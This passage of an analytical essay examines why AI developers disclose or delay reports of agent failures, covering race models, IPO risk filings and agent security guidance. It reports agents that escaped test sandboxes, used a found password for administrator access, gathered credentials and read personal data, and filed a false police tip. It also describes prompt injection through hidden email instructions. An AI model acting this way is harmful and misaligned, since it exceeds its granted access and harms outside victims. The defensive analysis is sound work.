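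Victims can also go public before the developer does, as Hugging Face and the Australian government did. Anthropic's July case is the best evidence that firms don't disclose only because they fear exposure, since the two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. But a firm that notifies its victims can no longer control whether the failure stays secret. By the end of 27 July, Irregular and at least two of the victims knew, and any of them could have gone to the press. The Philadelphia police published first, two days after Anthropic wrote to them. A company that wants to avoid publicity therefore has a reason to delay private notices too, although there is no evidence that this is why OpenAI was slow to tell Services Australia.

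OpenAI's statement explains Anthropic's search well. It explains the rest of the summer's disclosures much less well than the sequence of dates suggests.

### Why a firm may prefer not to look

A developer decides whether to search its logs before it decides what to say about them. Suppose that it doesn't know its v until it searches and that outsiders can't see whether it has searched. Searching is attractive if the developer can hide a bad result, because it can publish any v above t and otherwise stay silent and keep t. Its average gain from searching is (1 − t)²/2, which is 0.17 when p is 0.5 and 0.29 when p is 0.9. A rival's disclosure that raises p can therefore encourage a search.

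Suppose the developer must report whatever it finds, because the law requires it or because employees would otherwise leak it. Outsiders will then conclude that a silent developer hasn't searched, and will rate it at 0.5. A developer that searches and reports also averages 0.5, but publishing lowers that by c. If c is 0.2, it averages 0.3, so it does better not to search. Requiring developers to report what they find, without also requiring them to search, can therefore leave the public knowing less. This assumes that outsiders think no worse of a developer for not having searched, which may have stopped being true in July.

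Discovering a failure also starts legal deadlines, such as the UK's 72-hour limit for reporting personal data breaches, and creates records of when engineers knew. It may oblige the developer to stop work. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, and later paused some of its riskier training. It warned investors in a filing that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, a syndicated Reuters story. The longest pause in the filing delayed a new base model by more than a month, but it was meant to protect the model from theft, not to respond to the break-ins.

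Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts suggests that searching for failures also takes a lot of resources. In a draft of the filing, Anthropic described its safety work as "resource-intensive" and its returns as unclear. It had said separately that safety took about 6% of the computing power used for its AI research in a sample week in July. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports both statements.

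Some customers would prefer that the developer keep no records of their use. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new Anthropic system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with "zero data retention". Automated monitoring can catch a problem as it happens, but nobody can later read a transcript that the company never stored. This will matter more for failures at customers' sites than it has for the incidents so far, most of which came from the developers' own tests.

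Even so, both OpenAI and Anthropic searched for failures on a very large scale. One reason may be that a developer that doesn't search leaves victims and volunteers to discover its failures. Another is that it can't fix a fault it hasn't found. A developer can also benefit from publishing the scale of its search. Anthropic reported six intrusions in 141,006 runs, or one in about 23,500, and a reader who knows the number of runs will think better of the company than one who knows only the number of intrusions. If developers routinely published such figures, a firm that had never searched could no longer appear to be average.

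### Lawsuits and other costs

The c in these models stands for several costs, and lawyers probably worry most about lawsuits. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may show what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew at the time. Those details would help anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but they would help a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor just as much. This has already happened to OpenAI, whose own technical report contains the best support for Senator Hawley's accusation against the company.

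But OpenAI also got into trouble with both Hawley and the EU's AI Office for saying too little. More detail therefore doesn't always do a firm more harm, since a vague report can lead to an investigation that a fuller one might have prevented.

How much a developer might have to pay is unclear. Anthropic wrote in its draft prospectus that the liability caps in its customer contracts may not be "enforceable or adequate" for what autonomous agents do, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. Courts haven't settled whether an agent's actions count as a product or a service, or when they bind the person who deployed it. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, rejected the idea that agents "break loose" on their own and suggested that developers or users would be liable. A contract cap also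 would not limit claims from third parties such as Hugging Face and Services Australia, which weren't acting as customers when OpenAI's agents entered their systems.

Insurance may not give a firm enough reason to report its failures in detail. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Hoefer argues that insurers would learn from incident reports which controls reduce risk. That could make cover cheaper for everybody, including developers that published nothing, so it gives no single firm much reason to publish first.

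Detailed failure reports help attackers less than developers' caution about transcripts might suggest. Anthropic wrote in July that Claude had used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, which any competent attacker already knows. Developers have a better reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, but mostly only until the owner has fixed them.

A frank report might help a firm recruit researchers who care about safety and put off those who dislike bad headlines. I have found no figures for either effect, and there may never be any, because a developer's hiring depends on so much else. Existing staff have a clearer influence, because employees who disagree with a firm's silence may talk to reporters, as some did in the wiki case, and that raises q.

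A firm that reports early may also influence the rules. According to Hoefer, within a week of Anthropic's October report the White House's Super Intelligence Force had put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents, and federal guidance came out the next day. Officials designing such a process are likely to look at existing reports. Anthropic's July report serves the company's interests here, because it calls for a wider discussion of how to test agents safely, which shifts some attention from the model to the test. It is unclear whether officials have drawn on that report.

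A developer's wording shows what it expects its customers to do. Smith explains that a firm's incentive to disclose depends on whether the news also applies to its competitors. Customers have no better developer to switch to if every developer shares the fault, but they may switch to a rival if the fault is in one company's model. Meta presented its incident as a shared problem by drawing a comparison with "other companies". Anthropic, whose disclosure followed OpenAI's more dramatic case, listed how its own incidents differed.

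### What happened to companies that reported data breaches

There is more evidence on data breaches because many of the breached companies are publicly traded. In an event study, researchers compare a company's share price around an announcement with the price predicted from the wider market's movement. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that breached companies lost about 2.1% of their market value within two days of the announcement.

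That figure combines the harm from the breach with the harm from announcing it. *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) came closer to separating the two by comparing attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share prices fell by about 0.7% in the month of a voluntary disclosure and by about 3.6% in the month when a withheld attack was discovered.

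Some of the 2.9% gap in company value may be a penalty for hiding an attack, but nobody knows how much. According to the study, managers probably withheld the more severe attacks, as the disclosure models predict, and those would have hurt the share price even if disclosed. By the study's estimate, managers disclose when investors already put the chance of an attack at around 40%, which supports Dye's idea that investors' suspicion leads managers to disclose.

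Data breaches are only loosely comparable to agent failures. A company that reports a breach is usually the victim of a crime, and its customers may sympathise, whereas a developer whose agent broke into somebody else's database is the source of the harm. OpenAI and Anthropic also had no public share price during the summer, and Google and Meta are so large that it would be hard to detect the effect of one test that went wrong in an event study.

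### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, on 26 October. A company must describe the risks to its business in such a filing, and Anthropic's took up 93 of 335 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That length is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because companies going public commonly list many risks, as the IPO expert Jay Ritter told CBS News. Investors also find it harder to sue over a danger they were warned about.

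The passages on agents are still useful because they show what a company thinks it could lose by disclosing failures. Anthropic warned that misbehaviour by its models could bring public concern, regulatory scrutiny, litigation and reputational harm "regardless of whether such behavior results in actual harm", as quoted in NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. If that is right, reporting even a near miss can hurt a firm. Anthropic also warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Boston 25 News. If so, staying silent about its own failures gives a firm only limited protection, because its rivals' incidents can still harm it.

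The filing also covers the four break-ins, on page 48, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* (2026). In one of them, an early version of a model, stuck on an impossible task, used a password it had found to gain administrator access to an outside system. It then collected more credentials, changed settings and read somebody's personal information. Anthropic told investors that it had notified all the affected parties, which would include the organisation it was still trying to reach in July.

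NDTV called these failures "previously undisclosed", although Anthropic had already published all four incidents. The mistake shows that a detailed report on a company's website may not reach the journalists who cover the company, let alone its customers. Unravelling depends on the audience remembering which firms have disclosed their failures.

Investors, at least, still wanted Anthropic's shares. Anthropic (2026) priced them at $83 on 18 November, above its proposed range of $70 to $78, and increased the offering from 825 million to 980 million shares in response to demand, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). The shares closed 17% higher on their first day.

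Estimates of Anthropic's value fell around the time it published an incident report, but nobody can separate the report's effect from that of other events. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that prospective buyers valued the company at up to $2 trillion in early October but at no more than $1.5 trillion by the end of the month. Anthropic's report on the police tip and the government forms came out in between, but The Paypers attributes the drop to a briefing on the company's finances in the same period. A sharp fall in technology shares on 5 November then lowered the estimates again.

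### What customers did

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, as Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported. He was selling such models at the time. If he is right, a report that Claude kept attacking a real company should have cost Anthropic sales, unless customers gave it enough credit for having found and explained the problem. Anthropic's revenue for 2026 is consistent with either:

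| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Anthropic's reports on its own intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | Not given here | None |
| Second | $11.6 billion | 145% | None |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | July, August and September |

Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives the second-quarter figure, and Israel National News gives the third. The first-quarter figure is the half-year total minus the second quarter. Growth fell by two-thirds, from 145% to 47%, in the quarter when Anthropic began reporting break-ins. But 47% in three months is exceptionally fast for a company of that size, and growth of 145% was very unlikely to last whatever Anthropic published.

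*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) offers several other explanations for the slowdown. Users disliked some of the summer's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, some customers objected to how long Anthropic kept data from its Fable model, and demand may dip in the third quarter anyway. His list doesn't include the break-ins. Customers may have considered them irrelevant, since they happened in tests with the usual safeguards off.

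Anthropic's October revenue doesn't help much either in judging how disclosure affects sales. Its run-rate revenue, which projects recent sales over a whole year, rose from $71 billion to $81 billion during the month in which it reported the false police tip, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). But large customers often sign long contracts and take months to change supplier, so the loss of an angry one might not show up in the figures until 2027. Kahawatungu's other numbers also cover too little time after the first report. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 over the twelve months to September, but only two of those months followed the report.

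OpenAI's sales seem to have sped up even though it had the most serious known incident and drew the most criticism for its handling of the others. The Paypers reports that, according to a Reuters source, OpenAI told investors its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion, with faster growth since the launch of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI declined to comment. It had also cut some prices, and a better model at a lower price could easily have raised sales enough to hide a loss of trust.

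Measuring the effect of disclosure would require comparing two developers with similar products and similar failures, only one of which reported its failures. Google did not disclose its May breach until September, but it cannot serve as the comparison because nobody outside the company knows how serious the breach was, and customers could not have reacted to it before they heard about it. The revenue figures do show that business customers did not leave at once when a developer admitted to a break-in.

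## Does racing for the lead make developers less open?

Rivals can also learn from incident reports. When OpenAI wrote that its agents had escaped a test through a previously unknown software flaw, it told customers that its safeguards had failed and told Anthropic and Google roughly how good its agents were at hacking. In Verrecchia's model, revealing that capability to rivals would be part of the cost of publishing. Researchers who model technology races disagree about whether openness makes a race safer or more dangerous, and they mostly study openness about capability rather than about failures.

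### Why knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to one another. If it causes a disaster, every team gets 0.

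Take two teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, so that losing is as bad as a disaster. Suppose first that neither team knows either team's capability, and that both choose complete safety. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/2. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, which is an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and the loss cancel, so neither team cuts its safety and there is no disaster.

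Now each team knows only its own capability. If one team sets its safety at half its capability, a rival with capability x and safety s wins with probability x − s. The rival's expected payoff is s(x − s), which is highest at s = x/2, so both teams set safety at half their capability. The more capable team wins. Its capability averages 4/3 and its safety 2/3, so the average risk of disaster is 1/3.

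If both capabilities are public, the stronger team knows its lead, Δ. If it chose a safety level, s, above Δ, the weaker team could overtake it by dropping nearly all precautions. The stronger team therefore sets s = Δ, or s = 1 if the lead is larger than 1. The average risk is 5/12.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both know both |
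|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 1.5 and 0.6 | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Public information is dangerous here when the leader learns from it that a rival is close behind. A leader that learns it is far ahead becomes more careful. Which level of information is safest also depends on the parameter values. With μ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, the average risk is 50% when teams know nobody's capability, 78% when each team knows only its own, and 67% when everyone's capability is public. In that case, publishing everyone's capability is safer than letting each team know only its own.

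Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in *Information in risky technology races*, objected that the team with the higher score always wins in this model, whereas real research involves luck. They added a measure of how decisive a lead is. When a lead is not very decisive, cutting corners isn't worth the risk, and the race is safe whatever the teams know. When it is moderately decisive, private information is the most dangerous. Public information becomes the most dangerous only when a small lead almost guarantees victory.

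Nobody knows how decisive a lead in AI is. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, sets this at a level that gives a developer one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals a 55% chance of winning the market. That race is far from winner-take-all, but Gan chose the level to reproduce an assumed speed of development and did not estimate it from sales.

### Why hiding progress can be dangerous too

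Each team in Armstrong and colleagues' model chooses its level of safety once, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and react to each other. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, and a firm's capability advances at speed 1 when the firm goes at full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

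In this model, two purely selfish firms can hold AI development to the pace of safety research, because each expects the other to start racing if it cheats. But this works only if the rival notices the cheating. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suppose that a new AI model becomes visible, and starts to earn money, only after a lag L. A firm that races in secret gets a head start of length L before its rival responds.

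The effect of the lag is easiest to see with numbers. One of their examples has α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2 and a discount rate of 3. For simplicity, let disaster arrive at a constant rate λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Keeping pace is then worth 1/(3 − 1/2) = 0.4, and cheating is worth

B(L) = (1 − e^(−(1.5 + λ)L)) ÷ (1.5 + λ) + e^(−(1.5 + λ)L) ÷ (2 + λ)

Setting B(L) equal to 0.4 gives the longest lag at which the firms can still keep to the safe speed.

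| Disaster rate (λ) | Longest lag at which the safe speed holds |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None: the firms race even if each sees everything |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

If one unit of time is a year, the three middle rows allow lags of about one, four and seven months. These lengths mean little, because a discount rate of 3 a year would make the firms unrealistically impatient. But the pattern shows that secrecy changes the outcome only at intermediate risk, since firms ignore a small danger and avoid a large one whatever they can see. Openness makes the slower pace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because firms that both expect a race will race at every lag.

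*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that can stop developing but can't restart. If each firm is slow to learn that the other has stopped, both may race until disaster, because neither expects the other to respond in time if it stops. Faster news helps with that, but it also makes it more attractive to wait for the other firm to stop first. When the firms trust each other moderately, a little more transparency can ruin an agreement to stop immediately, and only much more transparency restores it.

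Frontier developers release new systems every few months and watch one another closely, so models in which firms react to each other seem to fit them better than models in which each firm chooses a safety level once. Their leaders have also described their choices as depending on what competitors do. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused, and that Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard. Armstrong and colleagues' result would matter more in a final sprint, when no developer expects to have time to respond.

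In Gan's scenario, three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common speed limit chosen for their joint profit would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. If every developer instead published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead and all would slow to about the same pace. These figures rest on assumed inputs, including the 75%. But the prize that drives the race also gives each developer a reason to withhold its own findings while reading everyone else's.

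### Reports that reveal both strengths and failures

An incident report reveals how capable an agent is if it includes details such as that the agent found an unknown flaw, worked unaided for 34 hours or ran on a stronger, unreleased model. The date of the intrusion, the prompt, the faulty setting and the number of people affected reveal much less. A developer worried about its lead could leave out the details that reveal capability and publish the rest.

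OpenAI's statement of 21 July advertised a stronger unreleased model but left out the earlier warnings. Protecting a technical lead doesn't explain that choice, though protecting a reputation might. Protecting a technical lead also doesn't explain why Meta gave no date for its incident.

Lessons from failures can also speed up the race. If they make everyone's safety work more productive, developers may feel safe enough to go faster. In Gan's scenario, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if nobody changed speed, but the developers speed up, so it falls only to 66%. Sharing lessons still reduces the danger in his model, but the extra speed cancels about a quarter of the benefit.

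Rivals may also learn from a failure report that a competitor has been cutting corners, and they might respond by cutting corners too.

### An experiment with 338 players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people respond to a rival's risks. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players. Each player ran an imaginary company in a race against one other. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units.

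Winners who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything they had earned in the race. Their chance of losing it was the share of rounds in which they had made that choice, multiplied by their group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players in the 90% group were no more careful than those in the 60% group (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations), and a player's general appetite for risk did not predict unsafe choices. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from the others by about a third of a standard deviation, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction. Its regressions suggest that players made fewer unsafe choices when the stakes were higher, while a figure caption says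 they made more.

The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis, which the researchers chose after seeing that the original predictions had failed.

| What had happened | Odds of choosing unsafe multiply by | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Rival chose unsafe last round | 1.90 | 0.001 |
| The same, allowing each pair its own baseline | 1.33 | 0.057 |
| Player is one step further behind, after both chose safe | 1.34 | 0.048 |
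| The same, ignoring the player's first choice | 1.27 | 0.113 |

If a player would otherwise choose unsafe half the time, odds 1.34 times as high raise that to 57%. The effect of falling behind is therefore modest, and it is statistically significant at the 0.05 level in one version of the analysis but not in another. It also applies only after both players have chosen safe. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimate reverses, and players further ahead took slightly more risks. Because unsafe choices also put players ahead, cause and effect are hard to separate.

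Players' response to a rival's unsafe choice looks stronger, but it shrinks once the analysis accounts for some pairs taking more risks than others throughout. The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. Players in each pair could see each other's choices and progress, so the experiment didn't test secrecy.

Anthropic reacted differently from these players in July 2026, when OpenAI's report led it to search its own logs and stop its cyber evaluations. One likely reason is that the players saw their rival get ahead by taking a risk, while Anthropic read about a risk that had gone badly wrong.

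### When competition rewards safety

Competition can also push safety spending up. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. A safer chatbot cuts the agency's costs and helps it take customers from rivals. The agencies as a group gain nothing from taking one another's customers, so competition leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit.

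How much more data each business aims for depends on the number of businesses, m, and on how easily customers can switch between them, γ, which runs from 0 to 1. Competition multiplies the value of a cost saving to each business by (2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ). With five businesses and γ = 0.5, this is 2.33. If doubling the safety data halves the number of accidents, each business aims for √2.33 times the amount of data that is best for the group, or 53% more.

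The supplier has weaker incentives because it pays for safety training that helps all its customers but recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, customers pay by subscription, and its general training carries over only partly to each customer's work (an exponent of 0.5 in Tsoy's formula). When the customers also do some safety training themselves, the supplier invests only a quarter of what would be best for the industry.

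OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are suppliers in this sense, so Tsoy's result is more encouraging about travel agencies than about frontier developers. The main model has only one supplier, so it doesn't capture the effects of rivalry among those three. It also leaves out catastrophic risks, and its customers bear all the losses from accidents, whereas Hugging Face was a bystander rather than a customer. Stronger competition can even reduce total safety investment by cutting the profits that fund it.

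The model also assumes that customers know how much the supplier has invested in safety when they negotiate the fee. Otherwise the supplier couldn't charge for that investment. Competition can reward a careful developer only if customers can tell which developer is careful, and incident reports are one of the few ways to find out.

### Late and missing system cards

The best-known cases of reduced openness during a race date from spring 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March, describing the release as experimental, and published its model card (Google's name for a system card) about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model.

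Both firms were releasing models quickly at the time, so pressure to ship may have contributed. But each firm's explanation also points to a gap in its rules. If a company can call a widely available model "experimental" or "not frontier", staff can skip the card without anyone deciding to hide something. A card that was ready but held back until after the launch would be much better evidence of competitive secrecy, and there is no sign of one in either case.

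The firms' later behaviour fits either account. OpenAI published system cards with GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, and Google published a model card with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Competition had hardly eased by then, which suggests that it doesn't always make cards late. But the firms had also been criticised and faced new transparency laws, so publishing on time is weak evidence that competition had never mattered.

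### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Developers account for competition in their safety policies. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards against severe harm, to let it adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

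In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the stronger team's rule in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows.

These clauses are good evidence that rivalry affects how much safety a developer will promise, but poor evidence that it makes developers secretive. OpenAI's clause requires an announcement, and Anthropic's rewritten policy relies more on published risk reports than the old one did. Both clauses also depend on the openness of other firms. OpenAI can't compare safeguards that a rival hasn't described, and Anthropic needs some idea of its rivals' unreleased models to know whether it is ahead. If it overestimates those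 models, it may carry on when it is far enough ahead to pause.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI paused some training of its newest models in August 2026 and paused more in September, when it also shelved a model it had planned to release in October. Anthropic's pauses had begun in July. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, voiced support.

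None of this would have happened if the race overrode everything else. Pausing delays a developer, and in Gan's model one developer's restraint achieves far less than a rule that binds everyone, because rivals only partly match its slowdown. His baseline implies that they wouldn't respond at all to a small one.

But the pauses don't show that competition was weak. They came after the attack on Hugging Face became public, when another break-in could have done far more damage than losing a few weeks of training. OpenAI had also just launched GPT-6 Astra, so it had a strong product on sale while it held back the successor. A developer with nothing competitive to sell would have found it much harder to pause. The better test would be a pause that set back a developer already behind its rivals and under no public pressure.

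A developer that announces a pause also tells rivals that its next model will be late. A firm determined to hide its position in the race would have paused quietly, though the news would probably have leaked because so many employees were involved.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each developer still gains as much from going faster as it did before.

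### How to tell competition from other causes

A developer could report an agent's failure late or in little detail because of competition, but also because of poor monitoring, cautious lawyers or company habit. Each cause would leave somewhat different evidence.

When poor monitoring delays disclosure, the firm discovers the failure late but reports it promptly. Anthropic's false police tip seems to fit this pattern. Competition can't directly explain why a firm didn't disclose a failure it hadn't yet found, though it might explain why the firm had spent so little on monitoring.

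If competition makes a developer less open about its agents' failures, it should delay disclosure most around launches, share sales and large contracts, and less when it is comfortably ahead. The details it withholds should be ones that rivals could use. It should also be more willing to tell victims and regulators in confidence than to tell the public. Meta's confirmation one day after it launched Muse Code would fit this explanation, but one case is weak evidence, and a pattern across ten launches would be more convincing.

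If legal advice rather than competition shaped disclosures, developers would leave out who knew what and when, even where those details reveal nothing about a model's abilities. Delays would end when a legal deadline arrived or a lawsuit settled. Drafts would be the best evidence, because they would show which sentences the lawyers cut. OpenAI's silence in July about its earlier alert fits legal advice better than competition, but it would also fit a simple failure to pass the information between teams.

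Secrecy that comes from a company's culture should be consistent. A habitually secretive firm would report failures late whether it was leading or trailing, and would treat an embarrassing outage much as it treats a break-in by one of its agents. Its employees might also describe warnings that managers ignored, as two did at OpenAI. If the firm's behaviour changed under new leadership while the race stayed the same, that would be strong evidence that culture was the cause.

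The most useful comparison is between Anthropic and Meta, which both had incidents in Irregular's test environments but reported them very differently. Dated internal records would show when each firm recognised what had happened. If Meta recognised its incident as early as Anthropic did, poor monitoring can't explain the difference in reporting, and the next step would be to read Meta's messages about the Muse Code launch.

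## Why do developers publish different advice on building agents safely?

Developers also publish architecture guidance, which is advice on building systems that limit an agent's permissions, tools and network access and record its actions. A firm can publish detailed guidance while disclosing little about its incidents, because guidance mostly tells customers what to do, whereas an incident report describes the developer's own failure. Meta gave journalists very little information about its 2026 incident, but nine months earlier it had published a rule for designing agents, which security companies now cite.

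Most guidance draws on seven controls, which would apply to the invented housing-form test as follows:

| Control | What it involves | In the housing-form test |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Only the access that the task needs | The agent can use the practice form and nothing else |
| Short-lived credentials | Passes that soon expire and that someone can cancel | A pass from Monday's test no longer works on Tuesday |
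| Isolation | A sandbox between the agent and other computers | The agent cannot read the tester's own files |
| Limited network access | A list of permitted addresses, with everything else blocked | The agency's live site does not load |
| Human approval | A person confirms risky steps | The tester sees the web address before the agent submits |
| Logs | A record that the agent cannot edit | An engineer finds the submission the next day |
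| A way to stop the agent | One command that halts every copy | The tester ends the run before a second submission |

The network limit alone would have prevented the false application. The other controls matter when that one fails, and they help most if they fail for different reasons. If a sandbox and a network block each fail independently once in 100 runs, both fail in the same run once in 10,000, but that can rise to once in 100 if they depend on the same server or settings file. OpenAI's agents got out through the package server that their sandboxes relied on, and Anthropic admitted on 31 August that it had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the test environment.

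### The Rule of Two and an email assistant

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot that reads new messages, searches the user's inbox and sends replies. Meta's concern is prompt injection. A stranger could send an email with a hidden instruction to find private messages and forward them. The model receives this text along with the user's request and cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from the stranger's.

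The theft needs three things. Email-Bot has to read the stranger's message, have access to private mail, and be able to send something out. Meta's rule is that an agent should have at most two of these properties within a session, in the wording that Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) reproduces:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
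- [C] It can change something or communicate externally.

Email-Bot has all three, so its designer must remove one:

| Property removed | What Email-Bot can still do | What the user loses | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Search the inbox and reply to trusted senders | Help with mail from new contacts | An attacker takes over a trusted sender's account |
| B | Read strangers' messages and answer them | Replies that draw on earlier mail | A stranger gets it to send something foolish |
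| C | Read everything and write drafts | Automatic sending | A hidden instruction distorts a summary |

If the job needs all three, the agent should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions, as Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* explains. For Email-Bot, the user could approve each message before it goes out. Evoke Security (2025) objects that this puts the burden on the user, "which we know fails". Anthropic's own training work gives this objection some support, because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty environments as false alarms. Approval should work better if the agent shows exactly what it is about to do and asks rarely, since a user who sees 60 requests a day will probably stop reading them.

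The argument for a fixed limit is that filters miss some attacks. If a filter catches 99% of malicious emails and its errors are independent, an attacker who sends 100 has a 63% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Removing Email-Bot's ability to send mail blocks the theft by that route, however many malicious emails get through.

Meta called prompt injection a fundamental, unsolved weakness of language models. *Agents Rule of Two* (mbgsec, 2025) welcomed this and claimed that some people at Anthropic and OpenAI still said it could be fixed. Individual employees may have said so, but neither company's published position was that confident. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that attacks on its browser agent still succeeded 11.2% of the time with its new defences on, and OpenAI wrote in December that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

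It can also be hard to decide which inputs are untrustworthy. Straiker, a company that sells security for AI agents, cites research in which five malicious instructions among millions of documents redirected an agent more than 90% of the time. A company's own files may count as untrustworthy if outsiders can add to them. Separating tasks into different sessions also gives weak protection if the agent carries notes from one to the next. A designer could let Email-Bot read strangers' messages in one session and send mail in another, but a summary passed between the two could include an instruction hidden in one of those messages.

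The diagram that Conffab describes labels the areas where only two properties overlap "Safe". Claude Haiku 4.5's false police tip shows why that label is too strong. The model was reading web pages (A) and could submit forms (C), and the false tip needed no access to private data (B). A customer who took "Safe" literally could build an agent that does the same thing. The tip is not a counterexample to a rule about prompt injection, though, because nobody had planted an instruction.

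### What the five companies recommend

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) is a guide for businesses, about 28 pages long. It begins by explaining that a valid credential gives an agent access but doesn't settle what the agent may do, so security teams must check whom it is acting for and keep its tasks within bounds. The longest chapter, about 13 pages, covers boundaries for agents' actions, and a checklist for the chief information security officer comes near the end.

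Anthropic's August 2025 framework for trustworthy agents puts human control first. Its example is the coding agent Claude Code, which by default can read files but must ask before changing them. In a 2025 paper on agent security, Google says agents should have a clearly identified human controller, limited powers, and actions and plans that people can observe. Its approach combines fixed rules, which a program enforces whatever the model decides, with checks by other models. Microsoft's guidance, as Straiker quotes it, is to "reduce the agent's ability to cause harm even when successfully manipulated". In a 2025 post on prompt injection, Microsoft also described marking outside text so the model can distinguish it from instructions, asking users for consent, and blocking known ways of sending data out.

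| Company | How specific the advice is | Failure rates the company has published | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
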